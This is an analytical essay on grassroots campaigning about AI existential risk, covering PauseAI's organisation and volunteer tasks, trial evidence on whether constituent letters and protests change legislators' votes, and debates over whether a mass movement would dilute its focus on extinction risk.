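# Grassroots advocacy as a role for non-experts in reducing AI risk

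## What do these groups ask ordinary people to do, and why do they think it helps?

Grassroots advocacy on AI risk is campaigning by members of the public, mostly unpaid, who want governments to restrain the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They are worried about existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or that humanity permanently loses control over its own future. Many of them want a pause on training more powerful general AI systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. They want an international treaty to impose the pause, because a halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

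For most of its history, AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems under control, relied little on campaigners. Many people in the field came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and that has funded and staffed much of AI safety. People in the field did technical research, took jobs at AI companies or in government, and briefed officials in private, which campaigners call the inside game. The outside game is pressure from people who do not belong to the institutions they want to change, through protests, letters and public campaigns. It is the work most open to non-experts, meaning people with neither technical AI training nor professional experience in policy. Whether non-experts are effective campaigners is a separate question from whether a pause is good policy, since someone who thinks a pause would be a mistake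 can still believe that campaigners are good at getting one, and worry about it.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It is now a federation of volunteer groups in more than fifteen countries. Meindertsma sits on its board, and Maxime Fournes is its chief executive. Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years building the French chapter unpaid. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a long post by da Rui and Fournes from mid-2026, gives the fullest account of the organisation's size and reasoning. The post is also an appeal for money, which is a reason for caution about the successes it describes.

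PauseAI US is legally separate from the PauseAI federation and has its own leadership and approach. Holly Elmore, who came to AI from animal advocacy, started it with small grants and individual donations, according to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, still named her as executive director in April 2026, and the group had three employees that summer. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* reports that the federation has formally withdrawn its support. Others in AI safety had already complained about Elmore's habit of publicly berating people who work at AI companies or mix with those who do. Her staff defended it as an honest statement of their view that such work is wrong.

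A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023. Two people, including the organiser, came to the first British one later that year, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Jones, in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, counted around 20 in Parliament Square in February 2025. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marching past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies on 28 February 2026, though it had organised that march jointly with groups whose main concern is the harm AI does now.

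The next big London march, on 21 November 2026, went from the BBC to Downing Street. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* put the turnout in the hundreds, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put it at around 1,000; the vaguer figure is safer. In Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a 33-year-old marcher who gave only the name Chris acknowledged that the danger sounded crazy and like science fiction, but said that many experts were warning of it. Every non-expert in the movement is in roughly this position. They have not assessed the risk themselves, but they have decided whom to believe and that the warning calls for action.

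PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. The Future of Life Institute, a much older nonprofit that also campaigns on AI risk and has given PauseAI a grant, spent about $17 million in 2024 alone. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI's money would last until October, that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, and that it could grow as planned on about $1 million. Fournes later reported a donation that would fund the central team for roughly two more months, until about December. He said PauseAI will go back to running on volunteers if the money runs out. A director of the Australian chapter said its volunteers would keep working whatever happened to the global office.

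### The tasks, from a minute to a full-time job

The smallest request these groups make is to send an email. PauseAI's Activoice tool lets supporters send a personalised message to a representative in under a minute, and each national chapter chooses which politicians to target. In the federation's first coordinated campaign, timed for an AI summit in India, twelve chapters generated thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

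A phone call takes a little more time and nerve. PauseAI US has been raising $10,000 for software that would show callers their representatives' current details, let them call from its website and log each call automatically. The group reasons that each extra form means some people don't call, and that officials learn less about what people think when fewer of them call.

PauseAI also asks people to advocate through ordinary conversation. Its guide for local organisers recommends starting with friends, classmates and colleagues, and always making a definite request, such as an invitation to a meeting at the library tomorrow at seven. In support of this approach, Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew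 mainly in whether they knew other participants and had organised before, not in how strongly they believed.

Handing out flyers or staffing a table takes a few hours and can mean talking to dozens of strangers. Volunteers also run film screenings, teach-ins and workshops where people write letters to newspapers. Meeting a legislator or their staff takes more preparation. After PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, several volunteers who attended, from several countries, met their own members of the European Parliament, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

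The work of running a local group has no set upper limit. The organiser sets up a chat group, finds a partner, meets each newcomer individually, and holds an hour-long meeting between once a week and once a month. PauseAI wants organisers to work backwards from a goal and set numerical targets for the steps. Its sample plan for an American group aims to persuade a representative and two senators to support a treaty through 10 pieces in local newspapers, 50 phone calls, 50 letters, some public events and meetings with all three offices. Members then take on parts of the plan, such as dealing with journalists or approaching trade unions and climate groups.

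Some volunteers do much more. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to give ten volunteers stipends of €175 a month through 2026. Its theory is that a small sum turns someone who sends a few emails into someone who can lead a chapter. One software developer quit his job after the Brussels conference and has volunteered full time since March 2026. He described himself in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post as a normal guy who could not work in AI safety but could organise events, post on social media and talk to people.

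### Two first contacts with politicians

Two founders of PauseAI Australia described how they started in the same discussion. One is a maths teacher who said he had no technical skills and no capital. He began writing to politicians in early 2025 and found that direct personal contact works, in that politicians sometimes met him and some gradually changed how they thought about extinction. He wrote that fifty people close to politicians would do far better, but that in Australia those people were not talking to politicians about AI, so a maths teacher was better than nobody.

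The other volunteer, who works in IT automation, found it harder. He spent about six hours on his first email. At his first meeting, where he says he was "woeful", a staffer told him that frontier AI was outside the MP's responsibilities and that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He left demoralised and rather disbelieving, because he had seen polls showing how many Australians were worried. The chapter has since made the job easier. Volunteers share sample emails and compare the replies, and an experienced member will join a volunteer's first meeting or take it over. For example, a volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after writing a single letter, and the maths teacher went in their place.

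These recollections come from people who stayed and were posted in support of a fundraising appeal, and the IT worker himself says that his measures of success are vague. They do show that someone with no standing in the field can get a meeting with a politician, and that a patient person can learn the necessary skills in a few months. It is less clear whether the politician then does anything differently.

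### Elmore's case for the outside game

In 2023, Elmore argued to a skeptical audience of effective altruists that AI safety had neglected public advocacy, the "outside game", because of a historical accident. Before ChatGPT, she said, most people thought dangerous AI was science fiction, so only quiet work inside institutions could make progress. The field attracted people who were good at that work, and they kept doing it after the public had become willing to listen.

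If that is right, an extra person adds most by applying outside pressure, and this need not take anyone away from research. Campaigning uses different abilities from research, so it can draw in people for whom the field had no other job. Elmore considered herself one of them. Campaigning also requires more effort than money.

She also responded to complaints that campaigners' demands were too vague to legislate. She argued that specialists draft laws and legislators then rewrite the drafts, while the public can convey what a law should achieve and show that many people want it. Campaigning therefore doesn't require technical expertise. A person can say they want a treaty without knowing how it would verify the size of a training run.

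Elmore also expected outside pressure to make inside work more effective. Her model was animal welfare, where the Humane League both negotiates reforms with food companies and protests against them, while more radical groups make its requests look moderate. An outside body that tests AI models depends on the companies' goodwill for access to them. She argued that with enough public pressure, the companies would want the testing for their own protection.

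She conceded that it is hard to prove what causes social change, but argued that the stakes are so high, and the work so neglected, that campaigning would be worth doing even if it only sometimes made the difference. I would not put much weight on the stakes alone, because they multiply the harm from a campaign that backfires as well as the benefit of one that works. The work has also become less neglected since 2023. ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs legislators, now builds public support too. When da Rui and Fournes wrote in their post that PauseAI was the only group organising a movement across continents, a sympathetic commenter named ControlAI in response.

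### The legislator who agrees and does nothing

Da Rui and Fournes make a narrower argument, which starts from an imagined scene. A policy expert gives a member of the European Parliament (MEP) an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk from AI. The MEP more or less believes it but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital, start a fight with an industry that her own government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who prefer to wait. She has had one good conversation about the issue and no letters from voters. Now suppose that for six months before the same briefing, her constituents had been writing to her about AI in a way that suggested they would remember it at the next election. The expert's case is no stronger, but the MEP now has enough voter support to act on it.

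The difference was that she now had a constituency, meaning voters who visibly care about an issue and whom a politician can count. On this account, experts make the argument, constituents give politicians an incentive to act on it, and neither group can replace the other.

The scene has one real counterpart, at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, where the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes report her remark twice, once as this request and once, without naming her, as a statement that she could not act without such support. Those are different claims, and neither account quotes her exact words. A single remark like this fits the theory but does little to test it, since a politician who makes it may be describing a real constraint or politely declining.

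Fournes also draws on his earlier career in finance to explain why politicians who agree in private don't say so in public. Fund managers keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does, but not if they are the only ones losing it. Politicians who speak up early about AI face the same risk, and a visible movement lowers it because they are no longer alone.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a mass of amateur letters can help even if the letters persuade nobody. They rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement gets political leaders' attention through four signals: worthiness (its members seem serious and respectable), unity (they want the same thing), numbers, and commitment (they will go to some trouble for it). Ordinary supporters supply the last three, and the practised volunteers who meet politicians in person supply most of the worthiness.

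Da Rui and Fournes say that a letter shows commitment because the sender took time to find the right politician and think about what to say. Activoice is designed to remove most of that time by letting people send an email in about a minute. This should increase the number of messages, but each one is then weaker evidence of the sender's commitment.

For the division of labour they borrow from Bill Moyer, an American activist and strategist who thought that lasting movements need four roles filled at once:

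- Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Da Rui and Fournes put scientists and science communicators here too.
- Reformers work inside institutions and draft policy, as ControlAI does.
- Rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance.
- Change agents organise citizens into a lasting force.

PauseAI claims the role of change agent in Moyer's scheme. It holds protests, as rebels do, but says their purpose is to show how many people care and how seriously. Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme a practitioner's heuristic rather than a law, which seems right. The scheme explains how PauseAI sees itself better than it shows that the role works.

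### Being ready before the crisis

Da Rui and Fournes expect a treaty to need a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a usable technical framework, and the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action. They think PauseAI can help with the mandate, the political will and the capacity to respond to sudden events. On responding to events, they follow the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe moments when an event brings in far more people than a movement normally has, and what had looked impossible briefly becomes achievable. Organising is urgent because only an organisation that already exists can use such a moment, since nobody can recruit and train organisers in the week that it lasts.

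In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly of extinction. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, and its director, Joseph Miller, said that everything had changed in a week. Turning such a surge into lasting support is harder. The London march two months later drew hundreds of people, or perhaps a thousand, which was a record for the group but a small fraction of those who had signed up. An insider's resignation set off the surge, not the volunteers' work, although the volunteers gave newly alarmed people a campaign to join.

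One objection from sympathetic readers of the 2026 post was that the US administration banned the AI model Fable with no visible public movement behind the decision. Fournes conceded that governments can act without a constituency, but said they will not adopt a binding and lasting international pause without one. He argued that such a pause would constrain both a powerful industry and governments' own ambitions, and that a measure imposed overnight by one executive can be lifted just as quickly by the next. This narrower claim is more defensible but harder to test, because no such pause exists.

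The other objection is that the federation has no chapter in the countries whose companies build the most advanced AI, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. One reader, who otherwise thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available, had not donated for this reason. He guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to go through if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, but admitted that he had no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers answered that their country trades heavily with China and is on good terms with Washington, and that smaller states can propose terms that neither power has to treat as surrender. They added that Australians cannot lobby Congress as constituents, so they compare advocacy in Australia with doing nothing.

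### What has to be true

The argument depends on concern about AI being common but unorganised. Polls suggest that it is common. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 76% of American adults worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI. Support for a pause was lower and varied between surveys. YouGov found 58 to 61% in spring 2023, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% when it repeated the question. But answering a poll takes little effort, and people may not vote on a worry they report when asked. The Australian IT worker had seen surveys in which four fifths of the public were concerned about AI, yet the staffer he met had never heard from any of them. PauseAI attributes this silence to a lack of organisation, though it could also mean that most people do not care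 very much.

Volunteers also have to ask for the same thing, or the politician counting them will not know what they want. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Fournes told the crowd at the February march that they had come with different concerns, including labour, art and democracy, but had all concluded that AI should slow down. In Tilly's terms, such varied concerns add to a movement's numbers but strain its unity.

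Politicians also have to respond. Even if people are worried and PauseAI organises them well around a single demand, their efforts won't reduce risk if a legislator's office logs the emails and she votes as she would have anyway.

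## Does contacting legislators or protesting change decisions?

Researchers have run two randomised trials, each in an American state, to test whether legislators vote differently after hearing from constituents. Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, worked first with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee, 2020) reports that Bergan randomly split 120 legislators into two groups, and the coalition used its email software to direct supporters' messages to only one of them. The targeted legislators received about three emails each. In *How to get responses from your legislator*, Bergan (2023) reports that the emails increased support on critical votes by 20 percentage points.

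The other trial, described in *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014), covered the 148 members of the Michigan legislature in 2011. A consulting firm phoned registered voters, described an anti-bullying bill and asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. Legislators were assigned 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Those assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none, and more calls did not produce a larger effect. Bergan thinks this may be because state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues, so a few calls are enough.

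The Michigan callers are about as close to PauseAI's non-experts as a trial could get. They had not been studying school policy, and many had probably not thought about the bill until someone phoned them about it. But they could offer a vote in the right district, which da Rui and Fournes say experts lack.

But the bills were much easier to support than a pause. Bergan warns that bullying was a low-profile issue on which the parties had not taken clear positions, and he expects smaller effects where an issue is prominent and polarised. Both campaigns also asked for a yes vote on a bill that was already before the legislature. A volunteer who asks for an international treaty usually has no such vote to request, so the legislator can agree without having to do anything.

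### From New Hampshire to Congress

Michael Dickens, a writer on effective altruism who reviewed both trials in *Writing Your Representatives*, was surprised that the number of emails was as small as three, but then worked out that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Three emails is therefore one for every thousand constituents. A member of the US House represents roughly 760,000 people, so the same proportion would be about 760 messages, sent to an office that already receives perhaps 3,000 contacts a week.

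Dickens built a model to estimate how many messages to legislators it takes to change one outcome. To be conservative, the model assumes that each message changes votes by less than the trials found. It then uses past congressional votes to estimate how often a swing of a given size would have reversed the result. The median estimate for a state legislature like Michigan's is 17,000 messages. For Congress, Dickens scaled this figure up by population, then doubled it because Congress probably gets more mail per person, which gave a median of 2.2 million messages.

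He prefers to use a mean for expected value, which gives one changed outcome per 1.9 million messages. At that rate, a campaign of 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing a federal vote.

Writing to legislators could still be a good use of time. Signing a pre-written letter takes about two minutes, so 1.9 million letters would take about 63,000 hours, or roughly thirty people working full time for a year. That is not much for a federal law on AI, if the estimate is right. But Dickens's 90% interval runs from 810,000 to 17 million messages, and it cannot account for the chance that Congress works differently from a state legislature.

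The model is also in tension with the Michigan result, because it gives every message in a normal-sized campaign the same value, while in Michigan 65 calls had no more effect than 22. If the first few messages have most of the effect, the value of another one depends heavily on whether others have already written. The Australian staffer who had never heard from a constituent about AI was in a situation similar to the one in Michigan, and the first letters to that office may have counted for far more than average. An American senator's office in late 2026 is unlikely to be in that situation.

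### What an office does with the message

Neblo (2025) reports in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that only one in seven eligible Americans contacted their representative in the previous year. *How congressional offices process constituent communication* cites staffers' estimates that at least 66% of incoming messages are form emails, and the true share could be as high as 90%. Offices cope partly by turning messages into data points and engaging with each one less deeply.

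A tally can still influence a decision. When House Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, one chief of staff had his office sort its messages into three groups: people who wanted to keep the law, those who thought the repeal bill did not go far enough, and those who supported the bill. The office concluded that most constituents who had written or called opposed the bill. A form letter counts in such a tally if it takes a side. A letter expressing general alarm about AI is harder to sort, and Dickens notes that ControlAI's form letter raises existential risk without naming a bill.

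In a 2011 survey that Dickens cites, congressional staffers said individual messages influenced them more than form messages, though most said form messages had some influence too. Staffers have a reason to say they listen to constituents, so their ranking of the two is probably more informative than how much influence they reported for each. If the ranking is right, PauseAI's one-minute emails lose some influence because they are so easy to send. Dickens thinks the New Hampshire emails were probably form letters too, but they seem to have worked.

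Both trials predate chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that congressional staff now use AI to sort constituent mail. House guidance also lets them use it to draft replies, provided they do not tell the chatbot who the constituent is. Most of the staffers interviewed did not know the rules. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* (September 2026) argues that constituent correspondence is the part of Congress's information system with the least capacity built around it. A fluent personal letter is weaker evidence that somebody cared enough to write it when software can produce one in seconds. Phone calls and visits are harder to fake, so they may gain value.

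The content of a message also seems to matter. Bergan and two colleagues asked a national sample of local elected officials to judge an imaginary constituent who had emailed about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer rated the writer lower on every trait the researchers measured, including sincerity. When the writer summarised and cited a study, officials were more likely to think the writer understood the issue. The experiment measured officials' opinions of the writer, not their votes, but it suggests that non-experts gain something by reading about an issue before they write.

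### Experts without voters

If constituents give legislators an incentive that experts cannot, expert lobbying alone should have little effect. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested this in *The Limits of Lobbying*, using four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual briefings on pending measures, and the researchers counted who then co-sponsored a bill or tweeted support. The researchers found no significant effect in any experiment.

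This evidence supports PauseAI less than it appears to. One of the three lobbyists was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who briefed legislators in person on veterans' bills. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and had no detectable influence, although he knew the legislature better than most PauseAI volunteers know theirs. A nonpartisan legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information, and their support rose by about 4 points after adjustment for differences between the bills. So information from a trusted source can move legislators even without pressure from voters.

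The experiments also can't be compared directly with Bergan's, because co-sponsoring a bill or tweeting about it is different from voting on it. In the last of the four experiments, no legislator tweeted, whether lobbied or not. Camp and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. The theory needs this comparison, but some evidence from one trial is limited support.

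Getting a meeting with a senior policymaker can depend on whether the advocates are seen as donors. In an experiment with 191 congressional offices, summarised by Porter Magee, an advocacy group asked for meetings and described the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors.

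Porter Magee, who runs an education advocacy organisation, also describes two trials of organising that was closer to PauseAI's long-term plan. In 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organisers trying to curb alcohol sales to young people held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years and recruited 2,415 residents. Bars and shops became less likely to serve young people. In a later trial in the Cherokee Nation, alcohol purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 points. These are good results for patient organising by ordinary residents, but the organisers targeted local shops, bars and police, which a few dozen determined neighbours can visit in person.

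### Protests and the weather

Researchers can't assign protests at random, so they use rainfall to estimate the effects of protests. Rain keeps some people at home, so two otherwise similar counties can have protests of different sizes for reasons unrelated to politics. Researchers measure rainfall against what is normal for the place and date, to avoid simply comparing wet regions with dry ones. If the counties that got unexpected rain later vote differently from the others, the difference in protest size is a plausible cause.

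The main danger is that a coincidence can look like strong evidence, because neighbouring counties share their weather and often their politics. One way to check is to rerun the analysis using rain on dates when nobody was protesting. If rain on those placebo dates also seems to predict the vote, something is wrong with the analysis.

Madestam and colleagues (2013) applied the method to the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, using 2,758 counties. Rain on the day reduced the later Republican vote, as a share of the population, by 1.04 percentage points. It did not increase the Democratic share, so the rallies probably brought out sympathisers more than they converted opponents. The researchers also tested rain on 627 placebo dates, and hardly any had as large an effect. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict the 2008 results, which the rallies could not have affected.

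Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) studied much longer-term effects. Rain on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, predicted weaker support for environmental spending in later surveys, most clearly among people who had been under 20 at the time. It also predicted more birth defects about ten years later, which pollution can cause, while rain on nearby dates showed no such pattern. The evidence for a link to pollution itself is weaker, because only carbon monoxide showed a clear change among the five contaminants they examined.

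Rain did not predict attendance at the Women's March of January 2017, so Larreboure and González (2021) used a statistical procedure to select other weather variables that did. They found that bigger marches raised voter turnout and the vote for female candidates in 2018. Selecting variables this way adds possible sources of error.

In a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, Klein Teeselink and Melios found a shift towards the Democrats, but the study failed its placebo test. Six of the nine placebo periods gave statistically significant results, and rain in the fortnight from 29 April, before the protests began, had almost as large an effect as rain during them. They suggest that weather in one month may be correlated with weather in the next. That may be right, but it would mean the study can't show that the protests moved votes.

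Protests seem to have the opposite effect when they turn violent. Wasow (2020) used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in the 1960s and found that they reduced support for the Democrats among white voters by about 5.6 percentage points. His evidence that nonviolent protests helped the Democrats is purely observational.

Dickens pooled the Tea Party and Women's March results, the only two that reported a comparable figure per protester, and left out the Black Lives Matter study. He estimated that the favoured side gains about 12 points of vote share for each 1% of the population that protests. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. When he assumed that two equally precise studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, the estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

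Taken literally, the pooled figure implies that a march of 1,000 people in London, or 0.011% of the city's nine million residents, would produce a shift of about 0.13 points, or one voter in 750. That would be a large effect for an afternoon of marching.

It is hard to believe, however, that the effect per person stays the same when the crowd is thousands of times smaller, and nothing in the data shows that it does. A small march might easily go unnoticed. The studies cover large American protests held in many places on the same day, for causes that already had a party or candidates to vote for. A Londoner persuaded by the November march would have had no obvious pause candidate to support. The studies also don't show whether small early protests grow into large ones, because all of them begin with protests that were already large.

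Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest movements, reviewed a broader range of research. It had medium confidence that protests can shift votes and public opinion, but only low confidence that they influence policy or what policymakers believe.

Charlie Harrison has looked to the European campaigns against genetically modified crops as an example of a protest movement that helped to stop a technology. In the late 1990s, activists, consumers and some governments turned against the crops despite a powerful industry, and the European Union approved no new ones for about five years. That long a pause is encouraging for PauseAI. But the campaigners had help from the mad cow disease crisis, which had badly damaged public trust in food regulators, and from supermarkets, which could take the products off their shelves. Farmers in the United States also kept planting the crops during the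 European pause. A regional halt still helped people who did not want to eat the crops, but PauseAI thinks a regional halt to AI would leave the main danger in place.

### Who gets the credit for AI policy?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. PauseAI US had urged its supporters to oppose the moratorium, and many others opposed it too, including state officials of both parties. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks PauseAI's role was small compared with that of Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, who campaigned against the moratorium from the right.

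The 99 to 1 margin makes it harder to tell whether constituents' calls mattered. A 12-point drop in support would not have changed the result, so if the calls mattered, they must have done so earlier, while senators were still deciding whether a compromise was worth defending, and there is no roll call from that stage.

PauseAI can more clearly take credit for a letter that 60 UK politicians signed in August 2025. It accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. PauseAI organised the letter, and most of the signatories probably would not have written one themselves. Google later gave the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, early access to Gemini 3, but it had backed government testing of new models in principle since 2023 and may have been planning to give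 access anyway. The letter is good evidence that campaigners can get politicians to sign a specific complaint, but much weaker evidence that they changed what the company did.

Events since September 2026 have made it even harder to tell whether advocacy influences politicians. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic sent tens of thousands of people to PauseAI's British campaign, but it also put the same warning in front of politicians directly. An MP who takes up the issue this winter may be responding to constituents' emails or to the news that prompted them. Counting emails and speeches before and after the resignation will not separate the two explanations, because the news would have increased both even if the emails had no influence.

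PauseAI could partly separate the effect of letters from the effect of news by copying Bergan's method. Its chapters already choose which politicians Activoice targets. The British chapter could randomly select half of the 650 MPs, ask supporters in those constituencies to write first, and then compare how many MPs in each half agreed to a meeting or signed a public statement. Both halves would be exposed to the same news, so any difference beyond chance would be due to the letters.

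## Would a mass movement lose sight of the gravest risks?

Even if letters and marches influence politicians, they could produce laws that have little to do with existential risk. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued in September 2025 that a popular movement would probably end this way, and he advised AI safety groups and their funders not to help build one. He attributes this to message dilution, in which other grievances crowd out a movement's central demand as it grows.

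Leicht argues that organisers will find it easier to recruit people who are already angry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies, because it takes a long time to explain how an AI system might escape human control. He thinks a movement stays focused on its goal through fixed demands and visible victories. AI safety advocates can offer neither, because the policies that would help keep changing and nobody can see the risk fall. He therefore expects the other grievances to dominate the movement, and politicians to satisfy its general demand for AI regulation with laws that do little to prevent a catastrophe.

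### Can a movement keep asking for the same thing?

Leicht gives two examples of demands that aged badly: a halt at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) and rules based on training runs of about 10²⁵ calculations. The right rules depend on how good Chinese models are and on how much of a model's ability comes from its original training rather than from later refinement or extra computation when it answers a question. A small group of experts can drop an outdated threshold quickly, but people who have spent a year marching for it may see the change as a betrayal.

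Leicht thinks the British campaign to leave the European Union avoided this problem by uniting people with very different motives behind one large demand. He wrote that AI safety had no demand as ambitious, only modest ones such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. That may be true of many policy groups, but PauseAI wants a pause by international treaty, which is at least as ambitious as leaving the EU. Da Rui and Fournes chose it partly because a movement needs one clear demand. Fournes added in the discussion of their post that a precise demand makes a movement harder for political opponents to capture. PauseAI mostly leaves the details that Leicht expects to change, such as thresholds, to policy specialists.

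This answers much of his first point, but not all of it. Da Rui and Fournes also describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and say PauseAI would back a better one if it appeared. PauseAI would then have to redirect thousands of people who had joined to demand a pause, which Leicht thinks movements cannot do. Brexit is a warning here too, because Leave voters agreed on a word and British politicians then argued for more than three years about what it should mean. "Pause" similarly leaves open which models it covers and what would count as proof of safety.

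Leicht's point about invisible progress is harder to answer. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could check whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can count the extinctions that a policy prevented. Some apparent victories may even do harm. Leicht's example is a company that keeps its most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. Campaigners for a pause can count the governments that support one, but that measures the policy's popularity rather than the size of the risk.

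In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab said that climate groups with very different tactics stay united because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She was unsure whether groups worried about AI could agree on a similar goal.

### Recruits with other worries

The evidence on recruitment mostly supports Leicht. An organiser at PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other harms or grievances. When somebody raises data centres, the chapter's volunteers try to stick to facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

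In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Most Americans in the 2023 poll worried about extinction, but people can have that worry and still worry more about everything else on the list. The Seismic survey predates Coxon's resignation, so the ranking may have changed.

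Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, and John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, draw the opposite conclusion from Leicht's. They argue that if so few people put extinction first, everyday grievances may be the only way to get it onto the agenda. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. In his view, the industry will always have more money than AI safety, so people who fear extinction need allies. Sherman's main concern is existential risk, but he wants campaigners to approach parents worried about their children and towns worried about data centres, and to recruit ordinary people who will talk to their own communities. A March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

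McCoy calls problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres symptoms of one disease, which is that a few billionaires and executives are amassing power and answer to nobody. That view may unite a coalition, but the problems need different remedies. Even if Congress taxed AI companies heavily, compensated displaced workers and gave towns a veto over data centres, the companies could still train a system that nobody can control. The coalition's members therefore also need a shared demand that would reduce that risk, whatever their reasons for making it.

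PauseAI US welcomes anyone concerned about AI, provided they agree with the group's proposed solutions, its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer. An illustrator who wants a pause to keep her job adds as much pressure for it as someone who fears extinction. But she might stop pushing for a pause if a politician offered her a copyright law instead.

Leicht would keep these constituencies apart, in small groups that each speak for people with one concern. His example to follow is Encode, which campaigns as a voice of young people and has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Other groups could do the same for workers or artists. Such a group is hard to divert from its purpose, because it never promised to campaign on extinction. But a law against abusive images does not slow the training of more powerful models, so the plan depends on narrow groups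 lending their support when a bill on catastrophic risk comes up. Leicht expects them to provide political support from one campaign to the next, but he gives no reason why artists would use their influence on extinction.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, argues that campaigners should avoid voicing opinions on unrelated matters such as housing or immigration. It compares those who do to an astronomer who warns on television that an asteroid may hit the Earth, but keeps posting about zoning reform between appearances. People would reasonably wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay blames the American climate movement for taking up so many other causes that sceptical Republicans saw a package deal they disliked. This argument does not rule out campaigning about AI and jobs, but it is relevant to coalitions,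 because allies bring their other causes with them.

One commenter replied that AI safety's aversion to the left had also done harm by making it easier for safety-minded people to join AI companies instead of opposing them. The essay's author answered that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, and that Republicans were in power and some were already worried. Rogers admires the climate movement's breadth, while de Simone says AI campaigners must avoid its polarisation no matter what. Both have a point, since the climate movement made a distant danger familiar but also became a partisan cause in the United States.

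### Keeping control of the message

Another LessWrong user, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, passed on an argument from a private group chat that others would co-opt a large movement, which could then produce rules that entrench the leading AI companies or leave China alone in front. The chat's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator founded in 1887, which critics often cite as an agency captured by its industry.

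A second commenter pointed out that this story is about a regulator, not a movement. Experts who quietly win a new licensing law face the same danger. The first commenter thought private negotiation might still offer some protection that public pressure lacks, but supported public campaigning anyway.

PauseAI's main defence against drift is its structure. The federation's charter requires every chapter to adopt the same values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters can add to these but not contradict them. They use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. In mid-2026 PauseAI was also bringing chapters' web domains and social media accounts under central control, and national press enquiries were supposed to go to its communications director. Da Rui and Fournes consider drift "reversible by design".

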